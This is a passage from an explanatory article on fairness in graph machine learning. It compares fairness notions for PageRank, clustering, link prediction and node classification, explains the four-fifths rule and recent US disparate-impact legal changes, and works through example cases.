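A fair method should do better than random neglect, but NIFTY's result on Bail is practically the same. NIFTY reduced the GCN's gap from 7.4 to 5.0 points, and accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.7%. Using the GCN for a random 68% of defendants and giving the rest the more common label would also produce a gap of 5.0 points, with an accuracy of 77.4%.

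In the first section's example, the perfect classifier has a ΔSP of 0.5. Selecting every node has a ΔSP of 0 but classifies only four of the eight nodes correctly. Choosing between these two classifiers at random, with equal probability, gives an expected accuracy of 75% and a ΔSP of 0.25. Selecting the two best nodes of each colour improves on this mixture, because it also has an accuracy of 75% but its ΔSP is 0.

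Constant predictions are common in published results. In Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' table for German, where they use age as the sensitive attribute, 10 of the 27 models have a ΔSP of exactly 0 and the accuracy of a constant prediction. They also combine both measures into a distance from the ideal point:

distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + ΔSP²)

A constant prediction scored 29.5 percentage points in their cross-validation on the German dataset. Only four models did better, and none of them uses the graph's links.

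The measured gap also depends on when training stops. Qian and colleagues applied three stopping rules to NIFTY on German. ΔSP was 2.6 points when they chose the fairest round above a minimum accuracy, 8.2 with the lowest validation loss, and 5.6 with the highest validation AUC. A second set of results in the same paper gives 1.7, 1.1 and 6.9, so the lowest-loss rule has the largest gap in one set and the smallest in the other. In the most extreme case, choosing the highest AUC for FairGNN on NBA produced a model that made no positive predictions. It could still have the best AUC of the four versions, 0.80, because AUC measures only how well the scores rank the players, not where the cut-off lies.

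They propose a rule that considers only rounds whose accuracy, AUC and F1 score are at least 90% to 95% of their best validation values, and picks the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. Using the same rule for all methods removes an arbitrary difference between them, but one method can still give up more accuracy than another, so a single result per method is not enough. Dong and colleagues plot AUC against ΔEO for many settings of FairGNN on Credit. Similar curves for every method would show which has the smallest ΔEO at each AUC.

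Sasaki tested up to 96 combinations of method, network type and stopping rule on nine graphs, including three new ones whose nodes are people from the databases YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. The link between higher accuracy and larger gaps between groups was clearer on the new graphs than on the older ones. On Wikidata, the labels explain much of this. The task is to identify politicians, who make up 77% of labelled men and 21% of labelled women, so even a perfect classifier would have a ΔSP of 56 points. On Bail and the full Pokec graphs, by contrast, more accurate models tended to be fairer.

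### More groups, uncertain groups and changed graphs

Kariotakis and Konar define the gap for more than two groups as the largest difference between any two of them. Chance makes this gap larger as the number of groups grows. With 100 test nodes per group, a model that selects each node with probability 0.5 has an average gap of 5.6 percentage points with two groups and 11.6 with five.

A model can also be fair for each attribute but unfair for their combinations. In the eight-node graph, let r1, r2, b1 and b2 be young and the others old. Selecting r1, r2, b3 and b4 gives ΔSP = 0 for both colour and age, although it selects every young red node and no old red node. An auditor should therefore compute the selection rate for each combination separately, but each rate will have a larger standard error because it is based on fewer test nodes.

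Errors in the recorded groups usually make a gap look smaller than it is. In DBLP, where women make up 17% of the authors, software guessed gender from first names. If the guess were wrong for 10% of women and 10% of men, regardless of the model's prediction, about 35% of those recorded as women would be men, and 2% of those recorded as men would be women. A true gap of 10 points would then appear as 6.3. The gap shrinks this much because men far outnumber women, so even a low error rate among men puts many of them in the group recorded as women. If the errors depend on the prediction, the measured gap can also be too large.

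ΔSP can't be computed if nobody's group is known. Zhu and colleagues propose a substitute, GradDist, which measures bias from the gradients that Grad2Fair uses. They report that it detected bias in three synthetic datasets. Those tests don't show how well it works on real networks, so it can't safely replace group records. It is better to ask a random sample of people for their group and compute ΔSP on that sample, with its standard error.

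A result on one graph may not hold after the links change. Qian and colleagues altered the German graph by removing 4,000 of its 21,742 links and adding 2,500, while keeping the clients and their features the same. FairGNN's ΔSP rose from 1.8 to 18.9 points, and its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.5%. The accuracy gain is partly artificial, because the researchers used the true labels to decide which links to add and remove. But the rise in ΔSP still shows that a model with a low ΔSP on one version of a graph can have a high one on another.

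Both benchmarks from 2024 use fixed datasets, and the Pokec data date from 2012. A live site gains and loses members and links every day. To judge a deployed model, an auditor should compute ΔSP on a recent copy of the graph, then repeat the test on the same model, without retraining it, after the links have changed.

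## Choosing between the notions

An algorithm's output can be fair by one definition and unfair by another. In the eight-node graph, ordinary PageRank gives each colour half the score, but the best division into two clusters separates the colours completely. The right definition depends on what the algorithm distributes and who could be worse off as a result.

| Notion | What the algorithm distributes | What must be equal | Guarantee | What it leaves open |
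|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ-fairness | PageRank score | red's share and φ | exact with LFPR and FairRARI; exact with FSPR for some values of φ; none with reweighting | the scores of single nodes and the order of the list |
| Universal personalized fairness | each node's personalized score, without restarts | red's share and φ, at every node | exact with LFPR | which members of a group gain |
| Proportional representation | places in clusters | each group's share of a cluster and of the graph | none with the spectral constraint alone, except approximately on certain random graphs; exact or within set limits if the final step enforces it | how many links the clusters cut |
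| Hidden group membership | information in the vectors | the groups' distributions of vectors | none from a trained adversary | equal opportunity, and what other data reveal |
| Dyadic parity | predicted links | rates within and between groups | none with embedding methods; exact with quotas on the final list | differences between red-red and blue-blue pairs |
| Statistical parity | positive predictions | the groups' selection rates | exact with a quota for each group; none with penalties or adversaries | who is selected within each group |
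| Equal opportunity | positive predictions for nodes with a positive label | true positive rates | approximate with separate thresholds, which depend on past labels | false positives and wrong labels |

### Equal averages and equal distributions

Most of these notions are forms of mean parity, where the groups have the same average output, or distributional parity, where they have the same distribution of outputs. Distributional parity implies mean parity.

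φ-fairness is mean parity of scores if φ equals r, red's share of the n nodes. Red's average score is φ/(rn) and blue's is (1 − φ)/((1 − r)n), and both equal 1/n when φ = r. For any other φ, the averages differ.

The fairness constraint in spectral clustering is mean parity applied to vectors. For a yes-or-no prediction, the mean is the share of positive predictions, which determines the whole distribution, so statistical parity is both mean parity and distributional parity.

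The spectral constraint guarantees the groups' proportions in actual clusters, because a column of H that represents an actual cluster has only two possible values. The guarantee doesn't extend to the relaxed matrix, whose columns can take more than two values.

Hiding the group from every possible adversary requires distributional parity, which means that T, the total variation distance between the groups' vectors, is 0.

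The eight-node graph reaches this standard when fair spectral clustering divides it into two clusters. One solution has these rows:

| Nodes | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| r1, b1, r2, b2 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| r3, b3, r4, b4 | 0.354 | −0.354 |

The second column is one of the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 4. Each red node has the same row as its blue partner, so a node's vector contains no information about its group.

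With five clusters, however, an adversary can tell a red node from its blue partner wherever their values in the fifth column are not zero. This column has eigenvalue 6, and its values at the two partners are opposite. Each colour's values still average zero, so the constraint holds exactly.

### What one notion implies about another

If the vectors are independent of the group, every classifier that uses only them satisfies statistical parity (see the section on adversarial training). Conversely, if every such classifier satisfies statistical parity, then every set of vectors contains the same proportion of each group, which is distributional parity.

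Fair PageRank does not imply balanced clusters, as the eight-node graph shows, and the converse also fails. Consider a graph made of two separate stars, each with a blue centre linked to two red nodes and one blue node. The natural clusters are the two stars, and both have balance 1. But with γ = 0.15, the red nodes get only 35% of the PageRank score, because the two blue centres get nearly half.

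Universal personalized fairness is more closely connected to clustering. It requires every step of the walk to land on red with probability φ. Let f be 1 − φ at red nodes and −φ at blue ones. The average of f after any step is φ(1 − φ) − (1 − φ)φ = 0, so f is an eigenvector of the transition matrix with eigenvalue 0. If the matrix is symmetric, φ must equal red's share of the nodes, and all eigenvectors with other eigenvalues are perpendicular to f, as the spectral constraint requires.

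The neighbourhood version of LFPR produces a symmetric matrix on the eight-node graph at φ = 1/2. With its step probabilities as link weights, ordinary spectral clustering into two clusters would keep partners together. On most real networks the matrix is not symmetric, and even when it is, the result is only mean parity.

Dyadic parity needs more than group-independent vectors:

- The link predictor must use only the two nodes' vectors.
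- The comparison must cover all pairs. If a site considers only friends of friends, homophily has already influenced which pairs it compares.
- Pairs of a node with itself must make little difference.

Under these conditions, the predicted link rates within and between groups differ by at most T. The predictor links any given node to the nodes whose vectors lie in some set, and the fraction of each group that lies in that set differs by at most T between groups. Averaging over the given node keeps the difference within T.

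The last condition fails in the eight-node graph. With four clusters, each node shares its vector only with its partner. A predictor that links nodes with identical vectors would link 4 of the 16 mixed pairs and none of the 12 same-colour pairs, even though T = 0. The rates would be equal if each node counted as a match for itself. In a larger network with groups of equal size, if a predictor finds ten matches of each colour for a user, counting the user as one of them, then excluding the user leaves nine matches of the user's own colour and ten of the other.

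A small T also does not ensure a good parity ratio. Most pairs in a large network have no link, so a predictor might link 1% of same-group pairs and 0.04% of mixed pairs. The difference is below 0.01, but the ratio is 0.04.

### Setting φ by the four-fifths rule

Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues mention the four-fifths rule (or 80-percent rule) as a possible basis for φ. The rule appears in the 1978 guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate for a job as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

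One way to apply the rule to PageRank is to compare the groups' average scores instead of selection rates. Red's average is at least four fifths of blue's if

φ/r ≥ 0.8 (1 − φ)/(1 − r), or φ ≥ 0.8r/(1 − 0.2r)

If half the nodes are red (r = 1/2), φ must be at least 0.444. A minimum set at 80% of red's share of the nodes would be 0.4, which would allow red's average score to be only two thirds of blue's. The rule applies to both groups, so φ also can't exceed 0.556. Of the four real networks that Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues measured, only Blogs fails the rule, because left-wing blogs had 33% of the score and the minimum is 42%.

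However, a φ that meets the four-fifths rule for scores may not meet it for the people at the top of the list. In the DBLP rankings at φ = 0.3, FSPR put one woman in the top ten and the neighbourhood version of LFPR put five. Since 17% of the authors are women, their selection rate was 54% of men's in the FSPR list, while men's rate was 20% of women's in the LFPR list. Both rankings fall short of four-fifths, the first for women and the second for men, although ten places are too few for a firm conclusion.

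The rule also differs from ΔSP, because it uses a ratio:

ratio = 1 − ΔSP / highest selection rate

A ΔSP of 5 points gives a ratio of 0.94 if the two groups' rates are 90% and 85%, but 0.5 if they are 10% and 5%. On the Credit data, the GCN that Zhu and colleagues trained had a ΔSP of 11.9 points and approved about 69% of clients. Its ratio was therefore at least about 0.83, which would pass the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

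The guidelines use 0.8 as a rough threshold. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger one may not count if it is based on numbers too small to be reliable, in which case agencies may consider results from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. The rule is a warning sign and doesn't set a target share.

### Arguments for and against parity

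The case for parity is strongest when nobody knows what each person deserves. No record shows how much PageRank a blogger should have or which cluster a student belongs in, so the labels that equal opportunity requires don't exist.

Parity can also reveal a problem that nobody intended or can explain. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that automated hiring systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law, which can hold employers responsible for unequal outcomes without proof of intent. She writes that the central question under that law is whether a screening method measures what the job requires.

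The main argument against parity is that groups can really differ in the quality that matters for the decision. The perfect classifier in the first section has a selection ratio of 1/3, and equalizing its selection rates would force it to make errors. In lending, some of those errors are loans that borrowers can't repay, which harm the people parity was meant to help.

Another objection is that parity pushes organizations to decide by group. The US Justice Department announced on June 9, 2026 that its Office of Legal Counsel had found the EEOC guidelines unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. One of their provisions gives this objection some support. If the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, agencies usually don't ask the employer to validate its parts, so an employer can avoid a validation study by balancing the final numbers.

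But the guidelines don't require equal outcomes. An employer may keep a test with adverse impact if a study shows that the test predicts job performance and the employer has looked for equally valid alternatives with less impact. The Justice Department's objection is therefore stronger against requiring a fixed φ or a ΔSP of 0 in hiring than against using a gap as a reason to investigate.

Kleindessner and colleagues note that "proportional" would describe their goal more formally than "fair". The distinction is useful for all the parity notions, because an equal share can be measured, but whether it is fair depends on why it is wanted.

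### Legal limits on using the attribute

The EEOC guidelines distinguish between recording a sensitive attribute and using it to make decisions. They require employers to keep records by race, sex and ethnic group, with safeguards against misuse, so that adverse impact can be detected. They also state that selection should be based on ability to do the work, even under an affirmative action programme.

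The future of these guidelines is uncertain. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, or end private and state-law claims. Another National Law Review article reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission of the interpretive parts in November 2026, effective January 2027. The rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. In June 2026, the eCFR still listed a second copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978).

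A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its effects. It also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The test had been in Regulation B since 1977, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. The rule also prohibits or restricts credit programmes that target customers by race, sex or religion (Steptoe, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*).

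The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases. It argues that such cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

US lenders now have less federal pressure to reach parity and less freedom to use group membership to reach it. The greatest legal risk comes from setting separate thresholds for each group and from methods such as FairProp that need to know a person's group at prediction time. A penalty that uses the group only in training carries less risk, but group membership still influences the model, whereas computing ΔSP afterwards does not change any decisions.

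### A procedure and three cases

Four questions narrow the choice:

1. What good or harm does the algorithm distribute?
2. Does it affect single people, pairs of people or whole clusters?
3. What share should each group have, and why?
4. What may the designer change: the links, the model, the output or none of these?

When a site recommends contacts, it can show members of a group too rarely or keep the groups apart. A target for the group's total share of recommendations addresses only the first harm. Suppose 20% of users are red, the rest are blue, and every user sees ten suggested contacts. If red users see only red people and blue users see only blue people, red people fill exactly 20% of the places, but no suggestion crosses between the groups. Segregation depends on who is suggested to whom, so measuring it requires looking at pairs of users.

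Showing every user two red and eight blue people addresses both. In a network of n users, 20% of them red, each user then sees 2/(0.2n) of the red people and 8/(0.8n) of the blue ones. Both fractions equal 10/n, so the rate is the same whichever group the viewer and the person shown belong to. With five people of each colour in every list, a red person would appear four times as often as a blue one. The population share is therefore the natural target if the aim is equal visibility per person.

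The site controls the lists, so it can take the two highest-scoring red people and the eight highest-scoring blue people for each user. To do this, it needs to know the groups of the people it recommends but not the group of the user who sees the list. If members of a small minority want to find each other, setting a minimum number of cross-group suggestions may serve them better than giving everyone the same mix.

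**A division into school classes.** The good is the mix of classmates, the unit is the cluster, and the school can assign students freely. Proportional representation suits this case, with each group's share of the school as the target for every class. The school should not rely on the spectral constraint alone, since it can use the fair eigenvectors to keep friends together and then enforce the proportions exactly in the final step.

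For example, FacebookNet has 70 girls and 85 boys, who could be split into five classes of 26 and one of 25. With these class sizes, the lowest balance in any class can be at most 11/15, or 0.73, although the ceiling for the whole school is 0.82. One division that reaches 0.73 puts 12 girls in each of four classes of 26 and 11 in each of the other two classes.

The population share is a worse target for a very small group. If six recently arrived students share a language, dividing them proportionally among six classes would leave each with nobody in class to talk to in that language. Putting three in each of two classes may be better, and the school should decide this before it runs the algorithm.

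In a loan model, the unit is the applicant, and the two harms are refusing someone who would repay and lending to someone who can't. If the repayment records are reliable, equal opportunity is a better target than statistical parity, because it compares approval rates among applicants who would repay. But a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so past discrimination can still distort the labels. Approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off would provide some of the missing evidence.

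A US lender should not plan to use separate thresholds by race or sex. It can start with a model that ignores the links, since links did not improve accuracy on the German and Credit datasets. It can then compare true positive rates across groups and, subject to legal advice, add a training penalty on their difference. If the gap remains, it can look for a different model with similar accuracy and a smaller gap.

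Comparing only young and old applicants is too coarse a check for age, because opposite errors within each group can cancel. Dong and colleagues describe generalized demographic parity, which compares the average prediction at each age with the overall average and averages the absolute differences over all applicants. Applying the same calculation only to borrowers who repaid would check for equal opportunity.
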